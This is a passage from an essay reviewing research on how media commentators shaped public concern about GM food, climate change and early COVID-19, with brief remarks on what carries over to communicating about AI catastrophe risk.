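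Few of the people writing the news were science specialists. Durant and Lindsey classified 1,854 articles on GM food and other biotechnology published in 11 newspapers between January and June 1999. Political journalists wrote 32 per cent of the news articles on GM food, and science and technology journalists wrote 10 per cent. According to *Science in the Media*, a summary of the research by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, science journalists wrote none of the news articles on 11 and 12 February, when the story broke. The percentages for those two days would fit a total of only 11 articles, so the zero is less striking than it sounds, but the specialists' share never rose above 15 per cent. A House of Lords committee concluded that the way non-specialist journalists handled science was one of the main problems. But much of the story was political, and a science reporter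 has no special competence to judge whether ministers should have insisted on labels, or whether the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, had a conflict of interest because of his family's supermarkets.

Durant and Lindsey argue that eight campaigning newspapers drove the debate and the other three followed. Before February, opinion pieces made up about a third of the campaigning papers' articles on GM food, while the other papers published none. Hargreaves, writing for the British Academy, doubted that newspapers divide so neatly. Durant and Lindsey also identified the undeclared campaigners partly by their sensational headlines, so their finding that campaigning papers ran more of these headlines is partly circular. The early opinion pieces are better evidence that the campaigning papers moved first.

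It is unclear whether the newspapers changed their readers' views. Durant and Lindsey think public opinion and press coverage strengthened each other. Public concern had already risen by the end of 1998, and the *Mail* and the *Express*, which were competing for circulation, chose causes they expected their readers to support. An earlier *Sunday Times* campaign against the accepted science of AIDS had not won its readers' support. If editors were partly following their readers, some of the rise in concern would have happened without their coverage.

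The clearest sign of a single public figure's influence is in press coverage. On 1 June 1999 the Prince of Wales wrote about GM food in the *Daily Mail*, and commentary on GM food rose sharply that week, especially in the tabloids. His article probably caused the increase, but the increase doesn't show that any readers became more worried.

### Risk, benefit and trust before and after the peak

Frewer, Miles and Marsh (2002), in *The media and genetically modified foods*, provide the main evidence on public attitudes. They collected data before, during and after the increase in reporting, which they date to spring 1999. Perceived risk rose with the reporting and then fell again. Perceived benefit fell and stayed down, apparently permanently. Trust in the institutions responsible for protecting the public did not change.

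Mazur's hypothesis about the quantity of coverage would predict the change in perceived risk, but not the change in perceived benefit, which did not recover when newspaper coverage declined. This was the only lasting change, and a survey of perceived risk alone would have missed it. The loss of perceived benefit may well have mattered more than the change in perceived risk. Frewer's *Science, Society and Public Confidence in Food Risk Management* reviews evidence that people care more about what a technology will do for them or the environment than about the size of the risk, and that they will tolerate some risk in return for a direct benefit.

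The result for trust is more surprising, because the social amplification framework predicts that public disputes between experts will make officials less credible. Perhaps trust in officials was already so low that it could not fall much further. In early February 1999, before the story peaked, a MORI poll found that most people did not trust ministers to make the right decisions on food safety. This explanation is only a guess, though, because ministers and regulators are different people.

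Frewer and colleagues had no comparison group of people who missed the coverage, and newspaper coverage was not the only thing that changed. In the same months, political parties argued over GM food, supermarkets withdrew ingredients, the British Medical Association and the Royal Society published reports, and a study in *Nature* claimed that pollen from GM maize could kill a species of butterfly. Any of these could have affected opinion. The fall in perceived risk when coverage declined helps to rule out a steady growth of suspicion since 1996, because a steady trend would not have reversed. But people may also have worried less because supermarkets had removed the food. The lasting fall in perceived benefit is harder to attribute to the newspapers, since a slow trend could also have produced it. The surveys also cannot show that perceived benefit fell "permanently", only that it had not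 recovered by the last survey.

A good comparison group is hard to find. Almost everyone in Britain came across the story, and people who read the *Mail* differ from people who read the *Times* in many other ways. Americans might serve as one, since *Media Coverage Of Agrobiotechnology* found that British newspapers were on balance more negative about GM crops than American ones between 1990 and 2001. But Americans had not been through Britain's BSE crisis, so either the coverage or the crisis could have caused a difference in opinion between the two countries.

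An experiment that Frewer describes avoids this problem. Participants received either favourable or balanced information about GM food, which appeared to come from a consumer organisation, an industry association or the European Commission. Neither the content nor the apparent source made much difference. Participants' earlier attitudes accounted for almost 95 per cent of the variation in perceived benefit afterwards and 90 per cent of the variation in perceived risk. Those attitudes also largely determined how much they trusted the source, rather than the other way round. Nobody in the experiment received an alarming message, and receiving information once is very different from seeing months of front-page coverage. Still, the results suggest that a leaflet would not have reversed the fall in perceived benefit.

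Frewer and colleagues concluded that the amplification framework was a useful start in explaining such episodes, at least when the public sees a hazard as new and encounters it in a crisis. A report for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, HSE (2001), was more critical. It found that the framework raised useful questions but did not fully explain the media's effects, and it described media audiences as sophisticated.

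### Did the worry reach the shopping basket?

People who tell an interviewer that they would never buy GM food may still buy it. *Evaluating Consumer Response to GM Foods* (Marks, Kalaitzandonakes and Vickner, 2003) describes a French laboratory experiment in which people bid real money for biscuits. Before the bidding, 91 per cent said they would not buy food with GM ingredients. When they learned that the biscuits contained some, only 35 per cent refused them outright. Another 40 per cent would buy them if they were cheap enough, and 25 per cent didn't mind either way. People in a laboratory may bid generously to please the experimenter, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

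Evidence from shops supports this. Marks and colleagues report that their study of Dutch supermarkets found no sign that shoppers avoided products labelled as containing GM ingredients. The same three economists, Kalaitzandonakes, Marks and Vickner, examined the role of the press, also in the Netherlands, in *Media coverage of biotech foods and influence on consumer choice* (2004). A later European study, *Consumer choice*, covers the period after the European Union's 2004 labelling scheme came into force. Most respondents had a negative attitude to GM food, but over half said they did not actively avoid it, and 6 per cent had bought one of the few labelled products on sale.

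The studies show that a poll is a poor guide to sales, and that British supermarkets could have overestimated how many customers they would lose. British shoppers might still have behaved differently in 1999, because the Dutch shoppers had not recently read weeks of headlines about Frankenstein food, and some may not have read the label on the packet. The 2003 paper also had funding from the Illinois-Missouri Biotechnology Alliance.

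### How the supermarkets made it last

Supermarkets had good reason to remove GM ingredients quickly. Few shoppers would miss GM soya in a ready meal, but the last chain to keep it could expect criticism in the *Daily Mail*, which had already taken credit on 10 February for forcing Sainsbury's to label hundreds of products. Removing the ingredients was therefore a sensible precaution even if only a small minority of customers cared, or if most of them would stop caring by the summer. As in Goiânia, traders' decisions multiplied the economic effect of public fear.

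The first chain to put GM ingredients back would have revived the story, for the sake of a product in which its customers now saw little benefit. People who stop worrying about a food do not campaign for its return, so a few weeks of alarm could keep GM ingredients off the shelves for much longer. The withdrawal may also have helped keep perceived benefit low, because people could no longer buy the food and find that they liked it. Commentators were not solely responsible for the withdrawal, since the supermarket Iceland had acted ten months before the newspaper campaigns began.

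By 2000, according to Durant and Lindsey, Britain had also tightened its regulation of GM crops, and commercial planting had become less likely. Marks and colleagues argue that European policy relied heavily on opinion surveys, which exaggerate how many people would refuse GM food. If so, the worry people expressed to pollsters had a large effect on policy, whether or not it changed what they bought.

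### Was the distrust reasonable?

Many scientists saw the episode as a failure of journalism, and Blair complained of "two weeks of misinformation". The opposing view is that the public had learned the right lesson from BSE. Frewer cites the official inquiry, which found that there was a policy of restricting information about the disease from 1987, and that officials feared the public would react irrationally. At least 80 people had died of the human form when she wrote. She argues that it is rational to avoid a risk when it is uncertain and alternatives are easy to find. On this view, the newspapers were expressing a justified distrust that officials had created. When the BBC's science correspondent told Humphrys that supporters of GM food said it was not like BSE, Humphrys replied, "Well, they told us that about BSE." A quarter of newspaper articles on GM food before February 1999 also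 mentioned BSE.

Jack Cunningham, the minister in charge of GM policy, objected to comparisons between GM food and BSE. He was right that evidence about infected beef was not evidence about modified potatoes. But it did help people judge how far to trust official assurances, and those who couldn't assess the potatoes themselves had little else to go on. BSE therefore gave people good grounds to demand labels and independent tests, but not to believe every accusation. On 16 February, for example, the *Guardian* wrongly reported that Lord Sainsbury owned the patent on the gene at the centre of the Pusztai affair. The patent belonged to the American company Monsanto, and the editor apologised the next day.

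## Climate change: contrarians, party leaders and television weather presenters

The dispute over climate change has lasted since the late 1980s, whereas the dispute over GM food in Britain peaked within weeks. Some commentators have tried to raise public concern about the climate and others have tried to lower it. Researchers can compare what these commentators said with what specialists thought, because several teams have measured how far climate scientists agree. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, cite a study in which only 2 to 3 per cent of researchers were unconvinced that humans are changing the climate, and those few had much less standing in the field than the rest.

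American public opinion has been far less steady. The share of people who told Gallup they worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26 per cent in 2004 to 41 per cent in 2007, then fell to 28 per cent by 2010, according to *Shifting public opinion on climate change* from The Journalist's Resource. The scientific evidence did not weaken between 2007 and 2010, so something else must explain the fall.

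### Equal room for doubt

One possible cause is false balance, giving two sides of a dispute roughly equal attention when the evidence strongly favours one. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) looked for it in four leading American newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. They sampled 636 news stories on global warming from 1988 to 2002, excluding editorials and opinion columns. Of the 340 stories that dealt with the cause of the warming, 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to human activity and to purely natural fluctuations. Another 35 per cent reported both views but emphasised the human contribution, an approach they considered closest to the scientists' position. About 6 per cent stressed doubt, and about 6 per cent presented only the human contribution.

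In 1988 and 1989, most stories emphasised the human contribution to climate change. This changed in 1990, as a small group of sceptical scientists and spokespeople became regular sources and government officials began to rely on their arguments. Presenting both sides was also convenient for reporters, few of whom had the time or expertise to check scientific claims.

Opponents of a climate treaty tried to exploit this habit. In 1998 someone leaked a draft plan by oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups to recruit sympathetic scientists and train them in public relations, with a media budget of $600,000. The planners proposed to judge their success partly by the share of news articles that raised questions about climate science and by how often sceptical scientists appeared on talk radio, although neither measure would show whether the campaign had changed anyone's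 mind.

Boykoff and Boykoff's study has a similar gap, because it measured only the reporting. They argue that balanced reporting skewed public understanding and helped the American government delay action. Inkstain's blog post *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) objected that surveys had repeatedly found that Americans accepted the scientific consensus on greenhouse gases. If so, the coverage did not stop most people from learning what scientists thought. It may still have made them less worried than they would have been, but a poll about belief in the consensus would not detect that.

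A second post on the same blog, Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), accepted that there were significant problems in how journalists had described the science, but argued that Boykoff and Boykoff had confused what the science says with what people ought to do about it. Boykoff and Boykoff had also examined 367 stories about possible action and found that 78 per cent gave similar attention to cautious or voluntary measures and to urgent or compulsory ones. They counted this as bias on the grounds that scientists agreed on the need for compulsory action. But whether a government should force companies to cut emissions depends on costs and values as well as physics, so the 53 per cent figure is much better evidence of false balance than the 78 per cent.

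### 386 contrarians and 386 scientists

Petersen and colleagues compared media coverage of climate scientists with coverage of contrarians, meaning people who publicly oppose the established findings on climate change. They drew the names of 386 prominent contrarians from speakers at Heartland Institute conferences, people who were lead authors on a contrarian report, and people profiled on DeSmog, a website that documents climate disinformation. For comparison they took the 386 scientists with the most-cited climate research. They then searched about 100,000 articles on climate change, published between 2000 and October 2016, for these 772 names. The articles came from newspapers, broadcasters' websites and blogs, but not from social media.

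| Groups and outlets | Articles naming contrarians | Articles naming scientists |
|---|---|---|
| All 386 in each group, all outlets | 26,072 | 17,530 |
| All 386 in each group, 30 mainstream outlets | 2,482 | 2,463 |
| 224 published contrarians and 224 top scientists, all outlets | 16,670 | 15,896 |
| 224 published contrarians and 224 top scientists, 30 mainstream outlets | 1,619 | 2,235 |

The first row gives the paper's best-known result, that contrarians appeared in 49 per cent more articles than scientists. In the 30 mainstream outlets the two groups were almost exactly level. (The paper puts the difference in the third row at 1 per cent, but the counts give about 5.)

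The other 162 contrarians, who had no publications in the team's database of climate research, accounted for most of the gap. Subtracting the table's third row from its first leaves more than 9,000 articles that named at least one of them and none of the published contrarians. That is more than the whole gap of about 8,500 articles. The 162 include politicians and business people as well as commentators, though.

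But the way the team chose the names makes a gap in media visibility likely. Contrarians got onto the lists by speaking in public or by attracting the attention of a website that monitors them, while scientists got on by writing papers, and many of them hardly ever appear in the press. The median scientist appeared in 5 articles and the median contrarian in 22.5. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2020) agree in *Addendum*, a clarification published the following year, that showing only that contrarians are more visible would be tautological. Their better argument is that visibility doesn't match expertise. Even among the published members of both groups, other researchers had cited the scientists 7.6 times as often, but mainstream outlets had named them in only 38 per cent more articles.

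The counts also include hostile mentions, so an article that debunks a contrarian counts the same as one that quotes the person as an authority. When the team read 2,256 articles from six mainstream outlets, they found that most often the articles just mentioned people, and seldom quoted contrarians on a scientific point. In most of these outlets, only about 7 per cent of the articles featured both listed contrarians and listed scientists, compared with 12 per cent in the *Wall Street Journal*. These are minimum figures for balanced coverage, because an article could have balanced a listed scientist with somebody who was not on the list.

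Petersen and colleagues conclude that contrarians in new media crowd out the scientists' message. Their counts cannot show this, because a post on a contrarian blog does not necessarily take up space that a scientist would have filled. They also did not measure anyone's opinions, and people who read such blogs may have doubted climate science already.

### What moved American concern

In a 2012 study, Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins combined polls from 2002 to 2010 into a single measure of public concern about climate change and compared changes in it with five possible causes: extreme weather, the supply of scientific information, media coverage, elite cues, and campaigning by advocacy groups on both sides. Their model accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation in concern, according to State of the Planet's *What Really Sways Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012).

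Cues from political elites had the largest effects on public concern, which rose when Democrats in Congress issued statements calling for action and fell when Republicans voted against environmental measures. Republican opposition in these votes rose from 2008 to a record in 2010, while worry was falling in the Gallup polls. Unemployment was also rising after the financial crisis, which gave people something more immediate to worry about.

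Public concern was higher when there was more media coverage, though each additional story added less. Brulle and his co-authors treated coverage as secondary because its volume depended largely on politicians' actions and the state of the economy. This may understate the media's contribution. If a senator's speech worries people only because they see it on television, the broadcast is necessary to the effect, even if researchers attribute that effect to the senator. Commentators who repeat and interpret politicians' statements could have the same kind of influence without appearing as a separate factor in a model.

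Weather extremes had no effect on concern nationally, although people who live through a flood may well change their minds. Scientific articles, which the public rarely reads, had no discernible effect either. Major assessment reports and articles in popular science magazines did raise concern, but the effect of the political divide "dwarfed" that of attempts to inform the public, according to the study as quoted by The Journalist's Resource. The influence of communication also faded fast. Concern was high only while coverage was heavy and politicians were saying the problem was serious.

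Carmichael and Brulle later extended the analysis to the end of 2013, with a model that allowed the causes to influence one another. Elite cues still mattered, and media coverage still depended mainly on cues and the economy, but weather now had an effect and scientific information did not. Carmichael and Brulle warn that they had only 52 data points and had probably overfitted the model, so it may have matched chance movements in the polls. The 2012 study covered even fewer quarters, so its 80 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. The finding about elite cues is more credible because it held in both models, although politicians also speak up on an issue when they notice that voters care about it.

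### How one party can put off the other

Worry about climate change has also divided along party lines. Carmichael, Brulle and Huxster (2017), in *The great divide*, describe a large and growing gap between how Republicans and Democrats see the issue. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Democratic politicians contributed a good deal to Republican voters' growing scepticism.

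One study used nearly 200 opinion polls to track scepticism about climate science up to 2014, yearly from 1986 and quarterly from 2001. It compared this with the messages in news coverage, which it classified by computer. Scepticism moved with cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, even among Republican voters.

The proposed mechanism is a backlash. Suppose a Republican voter has no opinion on whether carbon dioxide is warming the planet and no practical way to check. She then sees a report in which a prominent Democrat calls for urgent action. She may learn little about carbon dioxide from it, but she learns which party has adopted the cause. If she usually disagrees with that party, she may suspect that the science is an excuse for policies she dislikes. She can become more sceptical this way without hearing from any Republican. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion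 About Climate Change* (2021) explains that people rely on such shortcuts most when a subject is too technical for them to judge, and that they may follow them with little regard for accuracy.

This result could be consistent with the finding by Brulle and his co-authors that Democratic statements raised concern, because their study measured worry and this one measured doubt about the science. If a Democratic campaign makes Democrats more worried and Republicans more doubtful, both worry and doubt rise in the country as a whole.

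Merkley and Stecula also tested whether party cues cause scepticism or only accompany it, in an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. They interpret the results as further evidence of the backlash. These workers are not typical of Americans, but that is less of a problem for showing that the mechanism exists than for estimating how strong it is.

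*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compared climate change with evolution to separate the effect of political cues from that of a general distrust of scientists. Many conservatives reject the scientific consensus on both. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more sceptical about climate change, but no more or less sceptical about evolution. If following the news made conservatives distrust scientists in general, it should have affected both beliefs. Tesler also found that opinion on global warming varied with the amount of ideological argument about it, over time, between countries and in an experiment.

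Commentators who want to raise concern about AI catastrophe therefore face a difficulty that the GM food campaigns did not. Inviting a well-known politician onto a show may increase concern among that politician's supporters and reduce it among opponents. A host whom the audience associates with one party could have the same effect.

### Weather presenters as climate educators

Local television weather presenters reach viewers across party lines, who trust them as a source on global warming. Most presenters are not climate researchers, and for years many did not side with climate researchers. Ed Maibach, who directs the Center for Climate Change Communication at George Mason University, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) that many presenters profoundly distrusted climate models. They saw their own forecasting models go wrong every week, so they doubted that anyone could project the climate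 50 years ahead.

Maibach's surveys also found that many presenters wanted to explain the subject but had no time to find local data and turn it into graphics. His centre and Climate Central, a non-profit organisation, began supplying the data and graphics through a programme called Climate Matters. Jim Gandy, the chief meteorologist at WLTX in Columbia, South Carolina, was the first presenter to take part. The station broadcast 13 segments of about two minutes each during its nightly weather reports over a year.

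In *Climate Change Education Through TV Weathercasts* (2014), Zhao, Maibach and colleagues evaluated the trial through telephone interviews. Before it began, they interviewed 1,068 adults who watched local television news, about half on WLTX and half on competing stations. A year later they re-interviewed 502 of them, along with a new random sample of 910 residents. People who had seen the segments were more likely to hold a range of science-based beliefs about climate change, even after the researchers controlled for earlier beliefs, demographics and politics. The new sample showed a similar pattern.

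Zhao and colleagues call this a field experiment, but nobody assigned viewers to a station at random. People who chose WLTX, or who kept watching when Gandy turned to the climate, may have been more open to the subject in ways the questions did not measure. More than half of the original group also dropped out before the second interview. The comparison with earlier beliefs makes the result more persuasive than a single survey would be, but these doubts remain.

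Feygina, Myers and colleagues (2020), in *Localized Climate Reporting by TV Weathercasters Enhances Public Understanding of Climate Change*, avoided self-selection by randomly assigning 1,200 people, recruited online in Chicago and Miami, to one of two groups. Half watched a prominent local presenter give three short reports that linked climate change to the area's weather. The others watched the same presenter give three ordinary weather reports. The videos lasted less than six minutes in total, and participants answered questions straight afterwards.

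Those who saw the climate reports averaged 8.57 for concern on a scale from 1 to 11, compared with 8.12 in the other group. The difference of 0.45 is equivalent to a little under half of them moving up one point. They were also more certain that climate change was happening (by 0.33 points), expected more harm to people in their community (by 0.45) and expected it to start making the local weather worse about five years sooner. The effect on whether they blamed human activity was smaller (0.23 points) and not statistically significant by the usual standard, though it was clearer among the half of participants who answered questions both before and after the videos.

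Feygina and colleagues say the reports affected 12 of the 13 outcomes, but four of those effects met only a looser standard of evidence than researchers normally use. The reports made viewers somewhat more worried about climate change but no more confident that they could protect themselves from its effects.

The reports had similar effects on liberals and conservatives, with no sign of a general backlash. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to raise concern without dividing the public. The effects may have been due to the familiar presenter, the local examples or the absence of politicians, but the experiment did not test the same script read by a stranger or a senator. Participants answered questions immediately after watching a video, so their answers cannot show whether the effect lasted, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. Several of the researchers worked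 for Climate Central, and two were television presenters, so they had an interest in finding that the programme worked.

These results need not conflict with the time-series studies. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Brulle and Jenkins concluded that a strategy focused only on education was unlikely to raise public concern, but their data could not have shown an effect like Gandy's. Thirteen short segments on one station in South Carolina would not move a national average, however well they worked on the people who saw them. Unlike an experiment, which estimates a message's effect on those who receive it, a national time series also depends on how many people receive the message and what else they hear that month.

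The programme has since grown. Feygina and colleagues counted more than 770 participating presenters, and estimated that reporting on climate change during weather broadcasts increased by about 3,200 per cent between 2012 and 2018. The Center for Climate Change Communication now reports more than 1,100 presenters on its *Climate Matters* page, and notes that public understanding of climate change as a local problem has grown considerably. Nobody can say how much the presenters contributed to that understanding, because the weather, politics and other coverage changed over the same period.

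### What carries over to AI catastrophe

The idea of false balance is hard to apply to AI catastrophe. If 97 per cent of specialists agree, a debate between one scientist from each side badly misrepresents expert opinion. AI specialists have no such measured consensus about catastrophe, so a podcast host who invites one worried and one unworried researcher may be representing the field fairly. "Contrarian" has no fixed meaning here either, since it could describe someone who expects extinction or someone who dismisses the possibility. False balance can still occur on narrower questions where the evidence is clear, such as what a model did in a particular test.

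A partisan backlash, by contrast, could happen without a consensus. People would only have to come to see worry about AI as the other party's cause, whether or not the worry is justified. That possibility is a reason to look at the partisan gap in AI concern as well as the national average.

The weather presenters are harder to copy. A business or sports podcaster also has an audience whose trust has nothing to do with AI, and that trust might carry over. But the presenters were passing on findings that climate scientists had already agreed on, and they could connect them to hot summers and floods that viewers had seen. A podcaster would first have to decide which AI specialists to believe. The AI harms that listeners can already see, such as fraud or lost jobs, also differ in kind from human extinction, so local examples might make people more worried about AI without making them more worried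 about catastrophe.

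## Two television hosts and the start of COVID-19

In most of the climate studies, a commentator's effect was hard to separate from the effect of other news that month. Researchers had a better chance in early 2020, when Sean Hannity and Tucker Carlson gave their viewers very different accounts of the new coronavirus in February. Each drew about four million viewers a day on Fox News, the most-watched cable news channel in the United States. Carlson's show aired live at 8 p.m. Eastern Time and Hannity's followed at 9. Both were conservatives who broadly supported President Trump, and neither was an epidemiologist.

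Carlson devoted much of his programme to the virus on 28 January and returned to it repeatedly throughout February. Hannity discussed it in late January, then dropped the subject until the end of February, when he played down the danger and accused Democrats of using it against Trump. By mid-March, after Trump had declared a national emergency, both hosts were treating the epidemic as serious. Carlson had warned about the virus before most journalists and some specialists. For much of February even Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's infectious-disease institute, suggested that the virus would probably be contained. But Carlson later gave airtime to a virologist who alleged that the Chinese Communist Party had made the virus as a weapon, so his early warning did not mean that his later judgement would be reliable.

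*Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022) used this disagreement to test whether the hosts affected what their viewers did. The study is the best evidence so far that an individual commentator can change how people respond to a hazard.

### Measuring what the hosts said

The researchers first needed to show that the two programmes had been alike before the virus appeared. They used software to compare the topics and wording of programmes on Fox and its liberal rival MSNBC in 2019, and found that Carlson's was one of the most similar to Hannity's.

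The researchers then counted five words, including "virus" and "flu", in transcripts of Fox's seven evening programmes. Because word counts don't distinguish warnings from dismissive remarks, they also paid online workers to read the scripts. Five people read each episode that contained any of the words and answered yes or no to whether it indicated that the virus was likely to cause, or had already caused, many deaths or serious illnesses in the United States. Episodes with none of the words counted as a no. For almost all of February and early March, Carlson's episodes scored higher than the other Fox programmes, and Hannity's scored lower. The readers agreed with one another fairly well, but they did the work in early April, when it must have been hard to ignore how the outbreak had developed.

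Fox News complained of "cherry-picked clips" and said Hannity had repeatedly warned about the virus since 27 January, according to the Washington Examiner's *Media that also downplayed coronavirus try yet again to pin deaths*. The newspaper also quoted his warnings from 25 to 27 February. But the ratings came from whole scripts, and the gap between the hosts was widest in mid-February, when Hannity was not discussing the virus.

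### When viewers changed their habits

On 3 April 2020 the researchers surveyed Republicans aged 55 or over, 1,045 of whom watched Fox News at least once a week. They asked when respondents had first significantly changed their behaviour because of the virus, for instance by washing their hands more, keeping their distance or cancelling a trip. After allowing for demographics and other viewing, Hannity's viewers changed their behaviour about 4.5 days later than other Fox viewers (95 per cent range 1.9 to 7.0), and Carlson's viewers about 3.4 days earlier (1.0 to 5.7).

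Before 1 March, 16 per cent of the sample had changed their behaviour. Carlson's viewers were 12 percentage points more likely than other Fox viewers to have done so, and Hannity's were 11 points less likely. By 1 April, 92 per cent had changed their behaviour and most of the gap had closed. If the hosts caused the difference, they mainly affected how soon people acted.

The survey cannot show that they caused it. Someone who didn't want to believe in the danger may have preferred Hannity for that reason, and people may misremember what they did five weeks earlier.

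### Sunset as a lottery

To go beyond people's own accounts, the researchers looked at confirmed cases and deaths in about 3,100 counties. They measured how far Hannity's audience exceeded Carlson's in each local television market, and checked whether counties with a larger gap later had more cases and deaths. They controlled for Fox's overall popularity, evening viewing habits, and many other characteristics such as age, race, income, health and voting. Their preferred analysis also compared counties only with others in the same state. Counties where Hannity's audience was relatively larger did have more cases and deaths, but they might also have differed in ways nobody had measured.

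Ideally, a coin toss would decide which host each county watched. When that is impossible, economists look for an instrument, something that pushes people towards one choice and affects the outcome only through that choice. Suppose a city gives out free gym passes by lottery. Winners and losers should be alike on average, so any later difference in their health should come from the passes. If winners score one point higher on a health test, and the passes got an extra fifth of them to go to the gym, then going raised scores by about five points among the people who went because of the pass.

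*Misinformation During a Pandemic* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2020), the earlier version of the study, used differences in sunset time in place of a lottery. Americans tend to turn on the television after dark, and viewing peaks on average about two and a half hours after sunset, but the programmes air live at a fixed time. On 1 February 2020 the sun set at 5:15 p.m. in New York and at 6:05 p.m. in Louisville, Kentucky, which is much further west in the same time zone. Based on that average, viewing would peak at about 7:45 in New York and 8:35 in Louisville. When Hannity came on at 9, a larger share of people in Louisville would still be watching, so someone there who simply put Fox on in the evening was a little more likely to see him.

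Late sunsets might also spread disease in other ways, perhaps by keeping people in restaurants longer, so the researchers took Fox's popularity into account. A simple example has two pairs of towns, each with one late-sunset town and one early-sunset town. Many people watch Fox in the first pair, and hardly anyone does in the second. If restaurants cause the extra disease, the late-sunset town should do worse in both pairs. If Hannity causes it, the late-sunset town should do worse mainly in the first pair.

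The instrument is *Z* = *s* × *f*, where *s* is the share of households watching something other than Fox during Hannity's hour and *f* is Fox's share of the audience outside the two hosts' hours. One equation uses *Z* to predict how far Hannity's audience exceeds Carlson's, and a second relates cases or deaths to the predicted gap. Both equations also include *s* and *f* separately, so that only their product is treated as random.

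In the 2020 version, the researchers predicted *s* from sunset times. In the later version, they mainly used each area's usual viewing hours and kept sunset times as a check. The two methods gave similar answers, which is reassuring, but they don't independently confirm each other because they share *f* and most of their data.

The table gives the later version's estimates for a county where Hannity's lead over Carlson was one standard deviation above average, which would put it roughly in the top sixth of counties. The brackets show 95 per cent ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

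| Total by date | Extra, ordinary comparison | Extra, using the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, 14 March | 5% (1 to 9) | 36% (17 to 55) |
| Cases, 28 March | 10% (2 to 18) | 23% (−11 to 57) |
| Deaths, 28 March | 4% (0 to 8) | 26% (10 to 42) |
| Deaths, 11 April | 9% (1 to 16) | 33% (−1 to 66) |

These percentages are approximate because the researchers added one to every count before taking logarithms, as many counties still had no cases or deaths. When they excluded each county until its first case, the estimates shrank, and those for cases were no longer statistically significant.

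### How far to believe the county results

In *Information or Misinformation During a Pandemic* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman parodied an early draft with an imaginary study of how following various authors on Twitter affects the risk of dying from COVID-19. The imaginary study used the authors' book sales as its instrument. Gelman said the post was not a serious review, but he and his readers raised several real problems.

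One limitation is that the comparison between Hannity and Carlson has no baseline. More deaths where Hannity was relatively popular could mean that Hannity did harm, that Carlson saved lives, or both. The viewer survey provides a baseline by comparing each host's viewers with people who watched other Fox programmes. It suggests that Carlson strengthened his viewers' response to the virus and Hannity weakened his viewers' response.

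A reader of the blog pointed out that the researchers had no data on whether the people who watched Hannity were the ones who fell ill. Another replied that the claim was about counties, since a careless viewer can infect neighbours who never watch Fox. That is a fair defence of the claim about deaths, but it also makes the deaths rather indirect evidence about whether a host changed anyone's mind. The evidence that viewers changed their behaviour is weak too. Phone location data showed an effect on staying at home of at most 0.8 percentage points, and a second set of phone data showed no statistically significant effect. Bursztyn and colleagues think hand-washing and keeping a distance mattered more, but nobody measured those county by county.

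Gelman worried mainly that places differ in many ways that may happen to correlate with what people watch. To address this kind of objection, the researchers tested whether their instrument was related to a wide range of county characteristics, and found no statistically significant relationship with any of them. But the estimates for income and the shares of black and Hispanic residents were too imprecise to rule out a strong relationship.

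The timing is more persuasive. The gap between the broadcasts peaked in mid-February, the gap in viewers' behaviour about two weeks later, the gap in cases about two weeks after that, and the gap in deaths later still. A permanent difference between counties would not obviously produce gaps that rise and fall in that order, though it could if it made the virus arrive earlier in some counties and the others then caught up. Leaving out all five states with the best-known early outbreaks weakened the results but did not remove them.

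The size of the effect is harder to accept than its direction. The researchers estimate that the one-standard-deviation difference in the table amounts to shifting only about 1 per cent of residents towards Hannity. They built a model of the epidemic to see whether so few people could cause so many deaths. It could reproduce the results if the virus's transmission rate was about 27 per cent higher among those people when the gap was widest. Only about 5 per cent of the extra deaths would then be among them. But the researchers chose the model's settings to match the estimates, so it shows only that an effect of this size is possible.

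The researchers suggest that the instrument gives larger figures than the ordinary comparison partly because audience data contain errors, and partly because the instrument shifts viewing most in counties with older residents. They regard the ordinary comparison as a plausible lower bound. Its figures of 4 to 9 per cent more deaths are easier to believe than the instrument's 26 or 33 per cent.

### Do viewers treat opinion as fact?

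Fox and MSNBC have both argued in court that reasonable viewers do not take their opinion hosts literally. To test whether viewers distinguish opinion programmes from straight news, Bursztyn and colleagues ran an experiment in December 2020 with about 1,050 people. Roughly half were Republicans who watched Fox, and half were Democrats who watched MSNBC. Participants guessed a past statistic, such as the unemployment rate or the number of COVID-19 cases on a certain date, and won a gift card if they came within 5 per cent. Before guessing, they could watch one of four clips from their own channel, two from opinion programmes and two from straight news.

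About 75 per cent of the Fox viewers and 61 per cent of the MSNBC viewers picked an opinion programme, although the news programmes were more likely to contain the answer. Raising the prize from $10 to $100 made no clear difference. Among Fox viewers, the larger prize lowered the share choosing opinion by 2.7 percentage points, with a range from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5.

Random choice would have produced 50 per cent, so the MSNBC result is not very striking. Some participants may also have thought all four clips were useless and picked the most entertaining. The researchers doubt this, because 70 per cent of Fox viewers and 57 per cent of MSNBC viewers rated an opinion programme at least as likely as the news programmes to contain the answer. But "at least as likely" includes people who thought all four equally unlikely. The experiment does show that a prize for accuracy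 did little to get people to choose the news, which would matter for any host whose audience comes for the conversation and picks up facts along the way.

### The whole channel instead of one host

Simonov, Sacher and colleagues (2021) studied the whole channel in *The Persuasive Effect of Fox News* and estimated that a 10 per cent increase in Fox viewing in a zip code reduced compliance with staying at home by 0.76 percentage points. They used the channel's number in the local cable line-up as an instrument because it affects how often people come across the channel. The results for CNN and MSNBC, which supported lockdowns, were inconclusive but suggested a smaller effect in the opposite direction.

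This study measured behaviour more directly than a count of deaths does. It is less informative about any one commentator, because people with Fox on a low channel number will have been watching more of it for years, which may have changed their politics or their trust in scientists well before 2020. Comparing two hosts on the same channel removes most of that problem, so the two studies make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Both suggest that television had a small effect on whether people stayed at home.

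### Why these hosts may have had so much influence

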